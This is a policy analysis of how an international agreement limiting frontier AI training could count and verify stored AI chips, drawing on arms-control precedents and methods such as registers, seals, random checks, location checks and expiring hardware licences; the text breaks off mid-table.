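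In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses two build times from Epoch AI's database to work out how much notice a state should give before it leaves an agreement. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, which matches what Nvidia and xAI reported for Colossus. The figure for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site is 12 months, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

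The four-month figure also calls for caution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of Colossus and of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It found inconsistencies and concluded that official timelines are not reliable enough to use alone. xAI also saved time by taking over a dormant industrial building for Colossus. Lovely estimates that building a data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, and xAI skipped nearly all of that. A party without a suitable building would probably take much longer than xAI did, though most industrial countries have plenty of empty factories.

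Even a determined government might struggle to beat four months, because companies are already in a great hurry and their fastest builds probably contain little slack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A government could speed up slower projects more. By the same estimates, a company could build the same data centre almost 18 months sooner in the United States than in Germany, where the grid is badly congested. Much of that gap comes from queues for power connections and permits, and a government can override both in an emergency. Four months is therefore a better planning figure for 100,000 chips than the two or three years of a typical project, at least where a building and a power supply already exist. A party that tried to hide the work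 would presumably need longer.

A party can finish a very large run sooner by starting with fewer chips than by waiting for the biggest site. If it waits 12 months for a gigawatt site with 500,000 chips and then trains for 58 days, it completes 10^27 FLOP on day 423. With 1.4 million chips, it finishes on day 386. If it instead follows the Colossus schedule and starts training on its first 100,000 chips, it finishes by day 313. Gigawatt sites also open in stages, so their owners could start early too, but in all these cases the party needs at least most of a year.

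A run of 10^24 FLOP does not need a frontier data centre. A thousand H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, which many existing industrial buildings could supply. If installation takes 19 days, as it did at Colossus, a party with 1,000 stored chips completes the run 48 days after its decision. Storing chips in a warehouse therefore delays a run of 10^27 FLOP by many months, but delays the 10^24 FLOP run that the MIRI draft prohibits by only a few weeks. Finke likewise says that construction times may fall if an agreement restricts smaller data centres, since these are easier to build.

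Large construction projects are easy to see. Epoch AI relies mainly on cooling equipment, because a big data centre needs rows of chillers or cooling towers that are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images can also show electrical substations and lines of backup generators. These signs are not always dependable. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and the power plant may be miles away. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary buildings and show none of these features.

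Satellite images also can't show the chips, so analysts have to estimate their number from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half its estimate, although its figures were nearly perfect in the two cases it could check. For a site with an estimated 500,000 chips, an error of that size would put the training time for 10^27 FLOP anywhere between 29 and 116 days. The images also can't show whether a building is intended for a prohibited training run or for permitted inference.

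### Manufacturing new chips

Making the chips is the slowest route. A factory first forms the processors on a silicon wafer. In a step called advanced packaging, another production line joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Testing and assembly come last. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit the supply of AI chips through 2027. Wafers were not scarce, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

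How long this takes depends first on whether the factories are still running. Dean forecast that the world would produce AI chips equal to 25 million H100s in 2026. At that rate, the industry makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in about a week and 1,000 in about 20 minutes. The forecast seems to have been about right, if slightly high, since it put the number of H100-equivalents available by the end of 2025 at 18 million, while Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million. So for a party that controlled even a small share of world production, the main delay would be the time each chip takes to pass through all the stages of production, which must be months for chips that start as blank wafers. Chips that were nearly finished when the party decided to break out would be ready much sooner, and an inspector should probably treat them like chips in a warehouse.

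A party that needed more output than its factories could provide would have to expand them. TSMC reportedly increased its packaging capacity by a factor of 2.5 between 2023 and 2024, a pace that doubles capacity in about nine months. Accounting for the increasing difficulty of the work, Dean expected growth to slow after that to a factor of 1.65 a year, which doubles capacity in about 17 months. Both figures are for a company with unrestricted access to foreign machines and a booming market, so a state under an export embargo would expand more slowly.

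Chip quality also matters, because it changes p in the formula. Dean expected Chinese factories to produce chips about three years behind Nvidia's, and assumed that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. On those assumptions, a party relying on the Chinese chips would need about 2.5 times as many to train in the same time. With the same number of chips, a 58-day run would take about 142 days.

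Scher and colleagues estimate that returning to prohibited compute would take a decade or more if the parties had decommissioned both the chips and the factories. They give no calculation, and no state has ever tried to rebuild this industry from nothing, but the estimate is believable because the industry depends on ASML's machines. Most of the delay would come from rebuilding the factories. If the parties destroyed every chip but kept the factories open, they would add only the months it takes to make new chips.

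### The four routes compared

The times in this table run from the decision to the start of training and don't include the training itself. "Reported" means that a company or an outside observer gave a time for a real project.

| Route | Time until training starts | Main bottleneck | Visible signs | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a running cluster | Days, probably under 19 | Software, and connections between chips | Customers may lose service; almost nothing outside | Estimated, from the 19 days reported for Colossus |
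| Powering up an idle site that still has its power connection | Days to three weeks | Testing and repairs | Heat and new power use | Estimated, from the same figure |
| Powering up an idle site that has lost its connection | Up to about four years through normal channels; much less with generators or government priority | Electricity | New power lines or generators | The four years are a reported US average; the rest is estimated |
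| Installing 1,000 stored chips in an existing building | About three weeks | A suitable power supply | Deliveries | Estimated |
| Installing 100,000 stored chips | Four months at the fastest; two years or more for a typical large project | Power, permits and cooling | Building work, chillers and substations | Four months reported by the companies; typical times estimated from completed and announced projects |
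| Building a gigawatt site for stored chips | 1 to 3.6 years | Power and construction | The same, on a much larger scale | Partly measured from satellite images and permits, partly projected; the one-year figure is a plan |
| Manufacturing chips in working factories | Months, plus installation | Packaging and high-bandwidth memory | Factory activity and shipments | Estimated |
| Manufacturing chips after the parties have dismantled the factories | A decade or more | The whole supply chain | New factories and orders for chip-making machines | Estimated by Scher and colleagues, without a published calculation |

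## Counting rules and stored hardware

A party with 1,000 chips in a warehouse could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP about seven weeks after deciding to break out. An agreement's counting rule determines whether it limits those chips. This rule defines which items count toward a limit and how much each one counts.

Suppose a state has bought 20,000 H100s. It runs 10,000 in one data centre and has switched off a hall that holds another 5,000. It keeps 3,500 in boxes in a warehouse, 500 on a shelf as spares and 300 that no longer work. The last 700 are on a ship. How many of these chips count toward the state's total depends on which word the drafters choose for the counting rule.

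| The limit applies to chips that are | What this includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | The running data centre | 10,000 |
| Installed | The running data centre and the dark hall | 15,000 |
| Possessed, if they work | All of the above, the warehouse and the spares | 19,000 |
| Possessed, in any condition | All of the above and the broken chips | 19,300 |
| Owned | All of the above and the shipment | 20,000 |

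"Deployed" has no settled meaning for chips. In nuclear arms control it usually means ready to launch, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), so a warhead on a usable missile is deployed and one in a warehouse is not. A chip installed in a data hall that is powered down falls between the two, because it may need days to start work but is already in place.

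Under a cap of 10,000 operating chips, the state complies while keeping almost 10,000 more in reserve. A reserve like this helps most in a large run. At the speeds Dean assumes, 10,000 H100s need 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the state can add another 10,000 after 60 days (an invented figure), the run finishes on day 175.

A rule must also specify whose total a chip counts toward. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them. A limit on what each company owns would therefore barely constrain two of the leading developers. The MIRI draft avoids this by making each state responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction, whoever owns or rents them.

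### How earlier treaties counted stored weapons

START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, counted each country's warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile and bomber and multiplying it by how many of that type the country had. An empty missile silo usually still counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner destroyed it.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but it never defined a strategic warhead. The United States chose to count only "operationally deployed" ones, meaning warheads on missiles in their launchers, on bombers or in storage at bomber bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, American forces counted as 5,916 warheads under START in July 2009, while the State Department reported 2,126 under the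 Moscow Treaty at about the same time.

The United States left a small number of spare warheads out of its count, although they were at the same bases as warheads it counted. The Pentagon acknowledged that no physical feature distinguished the spares from the others. Its answer appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), the record of the hearings on the treaty.

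Russia had wanted to count each missile as carrying the most warheads it could hold, and to make the parties destroy surplus missiles. Stored warheads would then have mattered much less, because there would have been no spare missiles to carry them. The United States refused because it wanted to be able to reverse the cuts and did not want to pay for destroying launchers. The Pentagon also told senators that dismantling warheads cost far more than storing them.

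The United States could therefore undo the limit quickly. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said in February 2002 that the country could reload its forces within "weeks or months". An analysis in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record estimated that it could add more than 3,000 warheads by reloading.

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, dealt with part of this problem. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) that the limit of 800 was meant to make it harder to "break out". For example, when a crew removed a submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, the missiles no longer counted toward the 700, but the empty launch tubes still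 counted toward the 800.

New START restricted how many launchers could return to service, but missiles already in service often had room for more warheads. The treaty did not track or limit warheads after they were removed from launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how quickly the United States could now expand its deployed forces. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, with up to 800 weapons available for them. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. These differences are partly physical, since loading a bomb onto an aircraft is easier than putting a missile back in a silo, but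 the treaty was also most lenient about bomber weapons, which could return to deployment soonest.

A cap on data centres would have the same weakness if they were half empty. Suppose a party keeps 50,000 chips in a hall with power and cooling for 100,000. It could install 50,000 stored chips without any construction, perhaps in weeks, whereas a party that had to fit out a building would need at least four months. A rule about stored chips therefore also needs to count the empty places where they could be installed.

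### Storage that still counted

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted stored equipment toward its limits, so an alliance could not lower its total by moving tanks into a depot. It also limited how much equipment could be in active use. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023). The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* required the parties to keep the remaining tanks in designated permanent storage sites. Storage probably did little to delay the return of any one tank, since a crew could drive it out again. However, an alliance with 16,500 tanks in active units could have at most 3,500 in storage, and the other side knew which sites to watch.

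The treaty exempted decommissioned equipment from the count. In return, states had to report each year what they had decommissioned and could keep it at no more than eight sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* points out that the wording left unclear whether the limit of eight applied to each state or to each alliance, though the parties understood it to mean each state. The parties have since abandoned the treaty, but its combination of an overall limit, a lower limit on active units and a narrow exemption may be the most useful model for chips.

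Iran's 2015 nuclear deal also relied on storage. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, including about 1,000 of the faster IR-2m type. Under the White House's outline of the deal, they would go into storage monitored by the IAEA and be used only to replace machines that failed. This let inspectors know where the centrifuges were, but it also kept them intact.

In late 2020, after the United States had left the deal, Iran began putting IR-2m centrifuges back into the underground plant at Natanz. About 1,000 were running there a year later. Iran might have moved faster if it had wanted to, since it was using each step to pressure other governments. From February 2021 it also withheld IAEA camera recordings from the agency, which later said it had lost track of Iran's stock of centrifuges. The strikes of June 2025 probably wrecked most of the machines at Natanz, but outsiders do not know how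 many Iran still has in storage.

### The gap between chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI had reported roughly 15 million in late 2025, and the figure rose largely because companies bought the equivalent of about four million more in the last quarter of the year.

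Not all of these chips were running, and Epoch AI had to estimate how many were. If each chip started work one quarter after its sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of the year. A rule that counted only operating chips would have left out four million of the 20 million, or a fifth. If the delay was two quarters, about 12 million were operating and the rule would have left out two-fifths. Even four million H100-equivalents is at least as much computing power as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had between them at the time.

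The length of the delay is the weak point in this estimate. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. By late 2025, it said this happened "within weeks". If the whole industry took one month, the gap would shrink to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the stock.

But CoreWeave starts counting when it receives the hardware, which is after the chips appear in sales figures. Epoch AI explains that chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so time at the assembler adds to the delay. The 20 million also excludes unsold chips held by Nvidia and other sellers, so a rule that counted every chip in existence would produce an even higher total.

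Much of the gap comes from rapid growth. If the world's stock multiplies by g each year and installation takes L years, the share not yet running is:

share not running = 1 − 1 ÷ g^L

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. With g = 3 and a delay of a quarter of a year, the share of the stock waiting is 24 percent, close to the fifth in Epoch AI's figures. If an agreement slowed growth to 10 percent a year, the same delay would leave about 2 percent waiting, plus any replacements for worn-out chips. A party that still had a fifth of its chips in boxes would need to explain why.

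The choice of counting rule matters more after an agreement than before it. Companies now have a strong reason to switch on their chips as soon as they can, because idle chips earn nothing. Under a cap on operating chips, a party at its limit could keep buying chips but would have to store them to comply.

### Does a warehouse hold a cluster?

Because the MIRI draft limits clusters rather than total stocks, its treatment of stored chips depends on what a cluster is.

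The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Co-location alone is enough. As one example, Scher and colleagues give three servers with eight H100s each in the same building, without mentioning any cable between them.

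Other parts of the draft make this less clear. The commentary describes clusters as sets of interconnected chips, which chips in boxes are not. On the other hand, "any set of AI chips" could literally mean 17 chips in 17 cities. That can't be the intention, because another article lets owners keep small stocks outside declared facilities as long as they do not aggregate or network them. (A stock of exactly 16 falls into neither category, since the draft covers more than 16 and exempts less than 16.)

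The best reading of the definition is that more than 16 H100s in one place are a covered cluster, whether or not they are running or connected. A party looking for an excuse might argue that a chip without power has no "effective computing capacity", but this argument is weak because the definition adds up the rated performance of each chip, which is the same whether or not the chip is in use. The treaty should state explicitly that idle and unconnected chips count. It should also specify how large a "place" is, since one campus may contain a dozen buildings.

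MIRI added a second measure to the definition in April 2026. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a set of chips now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The change targets training spread across many small sites, but it also affects stored chips. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten boxed H200s exceed the memory limit even though they are well below the speed limit.

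The table applies the definition to some difficult cases.

| Stock | Is it a covered cluster? | What the wording leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 chips in boxes in a warehouse | Yes, because they are co-located | Whether neighbouring warehouses are one place |
| 500 spares beside a running cluster | Yes; the draft has no exemption for spares | How to treat small lots of spares at repair depots |
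| A truck carrying three servers with eight H100s each | Yes, if taken literally | Covered clusters must be in declared facilities, and a truck is not one |
| A hall of 5,000 chips with the power off | Yes | Little; inspectors must keep verifying that chips ordered off stay off |
| Chips stored apart from their cables and switches | Yes | The cables and switches do not count |
| Processors stored apart from their memory | Unclear | Whether an unfinished processor is an "AI chip" |

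Chips in transit are mostly a drafting problem. The draft already requires approval for each transfer and lets inspectors watch it, so adding a sentence that allows approved shipments on the road would be enough. The transfer rule also covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum size, so someone selling a single used chip would need to give 14 days' notice and get international approval. Scher and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since they say elsewhere that they chose not to require registration of every loose chip.

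Counting rules are harder to apply to parts stored separately. A party can't easily separate a processor from its memory and rejoin them after packaging, but it could stop production before packaging and store the bare processors and the memory in separate buildings. A bare processor plausibly meets the draft's definition of an AI chip because it is a specialised circuit designed mainly for AI. A stack of memory doesn't meet that definition, and the new memory limit doesn't cover it either, because the limit applies only to sets of AI chips.

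The draft's article on production would probably cover this stockpile, because it requires monitoring of processors and memory from fabrication onwards. But the parts might never appear in the register of clusters, even though a party with a packaging line could soon turn them into finished chips. The simplest solution would be to count each bare processor as a finished chip.

Networking equipment needs its own rule too. The draft's broader term "AI hardware" includes network equipment, power supplies and cooling, but the draft measures clusters only by their chips. The register must list registered chips' connections, but it need not list switches stored separately. A party that kept its chips in one warehouse and a full set of switches in another would have to report only the chips, though the switches could save it weeks of work.

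The draft covers ordinary stored chips well, but it doesn't limit how many a party may store. A state could register a million boxed H100s, update the entry every 90 days as required, and remain in full compliance. Other parties would know about the reserve, yet the state could return to prohibited training just as quickly as before. The draft allows its Executive Council to limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling, but the Council doesn't have to, and a limit wouldn't shrink an existing stockpile.

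### How much should count?

One argument for counting every chip, including those in storage, is that inspectors can establish the total more reliably than the number operating. The total changes only when someone makes, moves or destroys a chip. An idle chip can start operating in the time it takes to load a program, so a count of operating chips may be out of date the same day. Counting every chip also gives parties no reason to keep chips in warehouses rather than data centres, and it avoids disputes over whether the chips in a particular hall are really switched off.

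The obvious drawback is the reporting burden. The draft requires the type, location and, where available, serial number of every chip in a covered cluster, and there are millions of these chips worldwide. Large cloud companies already keep such records, so the burden would fall more heavily on the many smaller firms, universities and laboratories that own a few dozen chips.

Counting by co-location could also cover businesses that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If graphics chips in ordinary computers count as AI chips, a shop with somewhere between 50 and 160 PCs in its stockroom would have to register as a covered cluster. An exemption for consumer goods would solve this but create another gap.

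Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. This stops a party from hiding good chips in a pile labelled as scrap. But suppose a state started with 10,000 chips and 5 percent failed each year (an invented rate). If inspectors had not yet certified any as destroyed after four years, the state would still report 10,000 chips, though only about 8,100 would work. Under a national cap, the broken chips would use up room the state wanted for working ones, so it would have a strong reason to get rid of them and a fair complaint if inspectors were slow.

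START's counting rules caused similar irritation. Four American submarines had a total of 96 launch tubes that could no longer hold ballistic missiles but still counted as deployed launchers. Some missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others stored next to them did not, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. These anomalies gave the United States a reason to want looser rules later, though they didn't make START fail.

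Obsolete chips add little to total computing power because they are slow. Each one still needs as much paperwork as a faster chip, so exempting them is tempting, but it would be risky because better algorithms make old chips more useful. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a chip a tenth as fast as an H100 could train as good a model as an H100 can today in the same time.

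Governments may also object that they want a reserve. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary in 2002, defended the Moscow Treaty's reversible cuts on these grounds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rumsfeld and Russia* quotes him pointing out that no earlier arms control agreement had required countries to destroy warheads. A state that fears a rival will cheat on an AI agreement might likewise refuse to join unless it could return to training quickly. This is a serious argument against destroying chips, and perhaps against a low cap, but a poor one against counting chips, because a state can declare its reserve and still use it. A rival that knows about the reserve also has more reason not to cheat.

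The more likely obstacle is that each party will favour the rule that suits the stock it already has. The United States could not have kept its planned forces and also got down to 2,200 warheads under START's counting rules, so it insisted on different ones. A state with many chips in storage will presumably argue that only operating chips are dangerous.

A workable compromise, borrowing from the treaty on conventional forces, would count every finished chip, set a lower cap on those in use than on the total, and require the rest to stay at declared sites. Spares would count toward the reserve. A party could remove broken chips from the count before destroying them if it moved them to a few agreed sites. In the earlier example, a state that may operate 10,000 chips and store 2,000 would need 251 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with 175 days for a state with an uncounted reserve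 of 10,000. The compromise would make almost no difference for a run of 10^24 FLOP, because the 10,000 operating chips could finish it in under three days.

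## Keeping declared and stored chips accounted for

A cap that counts stored chips works only if the other parties can tell that the chips are still in storage. Suppose a state may run 10,000 H100s and must keep its other 2,000 at declared sites, as in the compromise above. Its rivals will want to know that the 2,000 are still there months after the last inspector left, and that nobody has replaced them with scrap.

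No international body tracks AI chips today. The proposed methods for tracking them come mostly from nuclear inspections and US efforts to stop chip smuggling, and some exist only as designs.

### One chip from factory to scrap

A chip's record should start at the factory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore watch all of them. They would check that the finished and rejected chips add up to the number of processors that entered the production line, and enter each finished chip's serial number in an international register. Some AI chips, including the H100, also hold a secret key, a long number used to sign messages that prove the chip's identity. A dishonest factory could falsify the count or copy the keys. *Verifiable Semiconductor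 Manufacturing* argues that no single technique gives enough protection at this stage, and proposes several layers of checks, some by neutral third parties.

The chip may then change hands several times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells to server builders and distributors, and the distributors sell to a large and scattered network of resellers. If the seller and the buyer both had to report each sale, the register would always show one responsible owner. American export records instead show how many chips a customer has received over the years, which may differ from how many it has now. Foreign data centres with a special US authorisation are an exception, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

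When technicians install the chip, its owner records the building and rack in the register. This is the easiest time to check the chip's identity, because it has power and can sign a message. The check doesn't cover what the chip computes afterwards. If the owner later moves the chip to a warehouse, without power it can no longer sign messages, so inspectors can rely only on the box, the serial number and the warehouse's security.

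A cheater could use repairs as an excuse for missing chips, so inspectors need to know how many failures to expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 annually. Chips under heavier use may fail more often, but an owner who reported 1,000 failures would need to explain them. Inspectors close a chip's record by watching its destruction and striking its number from the register.

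### The opening inventory

Once the register exists, inspectors can keep a running balance for each state:

chips that should be present = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed

The opening stock depends on what owners declare about hardware they bought before anyone was counting, and any error in it stays in the balance permanently. Two parties can witness almost every later change, such as a sale or a scrapping. Suppose a state owns 110,000 H100s and declares 100,000. Inspectors could pick serial numbers from the register for years and find every chip they ask for, because the other 10,000 aren't on it. The state could use those 10,000 to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

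Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips that already exist. Inspectors could check a state's declaration against the sales records of the few companies that make the chips, but these records become less useful with each resale. Bloomberg recently found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server builder Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records were accurate, but they helped only after somebody had found the servers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, mapped other routes that restricted chips still take to China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

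Even a small percentage error in declarations can leave many chips unaccounted for. Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If declarations fell 1 percent short of that total, 200,000 would be missing, twice as many as xAI first installed at Colossus.

The IAEA's early nuclear inspections concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The agency now considers a wide range of other information about each state. An AI inspectorate would also need to check a state's opening inventory of chips against imports, electricity use and intelligence reports before accepting it. Inspectors can register new chips at the factory, so the chips bought before the agreement would probably remain the least reliable part of the register for years.

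### What a random check can find

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of those declared. Suppose a party has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 percent, are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each chip picked has a 99 percent chance of being present, so the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. The inspector would therefore detect the loss about 95 percent of the time.

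The same calculation gives much weaker results for smaller losses. The last column below assumes the slower training speed used earlier.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Chance that a check of 300 exposes the loss | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance | Time the missing chips need for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 percent | About 300 | 29 days |
| 100 | 26 percent | About 3,000 | 290 days |
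| 17 | 5 percent | About 16,000 | Almost 5 years |

Small losses are harder to find, but a smaller number of missing chips also takes longer to complete a training run. If inspectors draw a fresh sample of 300 chips every month, nine checks have a 93 percent chance of exposing a loss of 100 chips before those chips finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. Monthly checks offer much less protection against post-training, which the MIRI draft limits to 10^23 FLOP. The same 100 chips would reach that limit in 29 days, and a single monthly check would probably miss the loss.

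The arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise fakes, but they may not. A 2026 US indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and prepared non-working replicas to show inspectors, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers attached. It also alleges that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If inspectors recognised only half of such fakes, the chance of exposing 1,000 missing chips with a sample of 300 would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

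A better check of a stored chip is to take it out of its box, connect it to a test server and have it sign a random number with its secret key. A replica can't do this, and neither can a dead chip with a genuine label. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first. The owner shouldn't learn in advance which serial numbers will be checked, since a day's notice may be enough to bring chips back from somewhere else.

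They also propose asking owners to send in selected chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them by an established courier to a nearby embassy or similar office, where staff would examine and return them. A chip that arrives on time was almost certainly in the country when the request came. This method works particularly well for stored chips, because the owner loses no computing and no inspector has to enter the site.

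Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make for repairs. That seems too optimistic for a check of this size. At the measured failure rate, an owner of 100,000 running chips replaces about 450 a year, so even one round of 300 requests would increase that year's swaps by two-thirds.

### Seals, cameras and supervised sites

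Seals save inspectors from recounting the same chips at every visit. Inspectors count and test the chips, close the container, and attach a numbered seal that nobody can remove without leaving a mark. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the contents should be unchanged. Inspectors can't use the seal to check what was in the container when it was closed, so mistakes from careless testing on the first visit will carry over to every later one. The method is routine in nuclear inspection, and the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's increasing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent for AI chips.

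Inspectors may discover a broken seal too late. If they visit every 90 days and a party removes 1,000 chips from a warehouse the day after they leave, it can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks, before the next visit. Cameras that transmit continuously would show the removal the same day. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with a camera is recorded. They also worry that a party could use AI to replace the live video with a fake. Adding laser scanners that detect movement around the stored items would help protect against this, because a cheater would then have to deceive two different systems at once.

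Any large power use in a data hall that has been shut down is suspicious, so a meter on its supply line would reveal a restart within minutes. Chips stored in a warehouse are even easier to monitor, because the building should have no equipment that can run them.

Chips are easier to account for at a few large sites than at thousands of small ones. The MIRI draft would require owners to move nearly all AI chips into supervised facilities. Owners would keep ownership and could use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Notes on the draft at If Anyone Builds It suggest an optional staged timetable in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under supervision in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips were present and that any ordered to be switched off had stayed off.

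Large sites should be easy to bring under supervision, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. It is unclear whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A staged timetable also gives owners of smaller collections several weeks to hide them. Moving chips to supervised sites could take longer, since those sites may first need more halls and power. Stored chips avoid most of that delay because they need only a guarded warehouse.

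The inspectorate could go further and monitor every gate. The START treaty let each side's inspectors watch the exits of certain missile plants in the other's territory. Scher and Thiergart think a similar system for data centres could be ready in less than two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could control them.

### Location checks from signal delay

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Light travels 1,200 kilometres in four milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time must be less than 600 kilometres away. If the landmark were in Singapore, that answer would prove the chip wasn't in China.

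A cheater can delay a chip's reply to a landmark server, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder, though Avellar and Grunewald point out that a party with private high-speed cables could do it if the inspectors had assumed ordinary internet speeds. Basing the distance limit on the speed of light would prevent this, but would enlarge the area in which each chip could be. A party could also take control of a landmark server, so the inspectorate would need several and would have to guard them.

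The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At 2025 prices, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s.

The check doesn't work for stored chips, because a chip without power can't receive the random number or sign it. The lack of a reply doesn't show whether the chip is in the warehouse, in another country or destroyed. An agreement could require owners to switch on every stored chip from time to time, but an owner with 100,000 of them would have to install a lot of hardware to power them. It is probably better for inspectors to test a random sample on site.

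A second limitation is that location checks can miss a breakout that happens within one country. A reading accurate to a few hundred kilometres can't distinguish a chip in a declared warehouse from the same chip in a secret data centre nearby. Discussions of chip smuggling tend to overlook this because smugglers move chips across borders, whereas a state can break out using chips it keeps at home. Location checks would help to stop chips leaving a country that has agreed to limit them, but they add little to what a seal or a camera shows about a stockpile inside it.

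### Licences that expire

Instead of watching a stored chip, the inspectorate could make it unusable without permission. It would issue each chip a digital licence, signed with a key that only the inspectorate holds. A secure circuit in or beside the chip would check the signature and let the chip work for a set period or a set amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the owner would have to apply for another, which the inspectorate could refuse. Who should share that power is a large, separate question.

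*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs. In one, about 10,000 small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each disables part of it when the allowance runs out. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. In another, described by the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea works commercially, but nobody has shown that it can withstand a determined state.

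The effect of cutting unlicensed chips to 1 percent of their performance depends on how many a party has. The 2,000 stored chips in the earlier example would perform like 20 working ones and would need about four years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. With 100,000 unlicensed chips, a party would have the equivalent of 1,000 working ones and could finish the run in 29 days, if it could connect them all efficiently. A large reserve would therefore need licences that stop the chips entirely.

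If a licence covers a set amount of computing, a chip stored with a month's allowance left will still have it when it comes out of storage. A thousand such chips could complete 10^24 FLOP before any of them needed a new licence. A licence that expires on a certain date avoids this, but only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't turn back while the power is off. The simplest rule would be to cancel the allowance before storage and require a new licence each time a stored chip starts up.

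That licence rule would make a stored chip much less dangerous even if inspectors lost track of it, but it wouldn't prove where the chip was. If somebody later found a way around the licence, every missing chip would work again, so it would be unwise to stop counting chips.

### What could start now

| Method | What it shows about an idle chip | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
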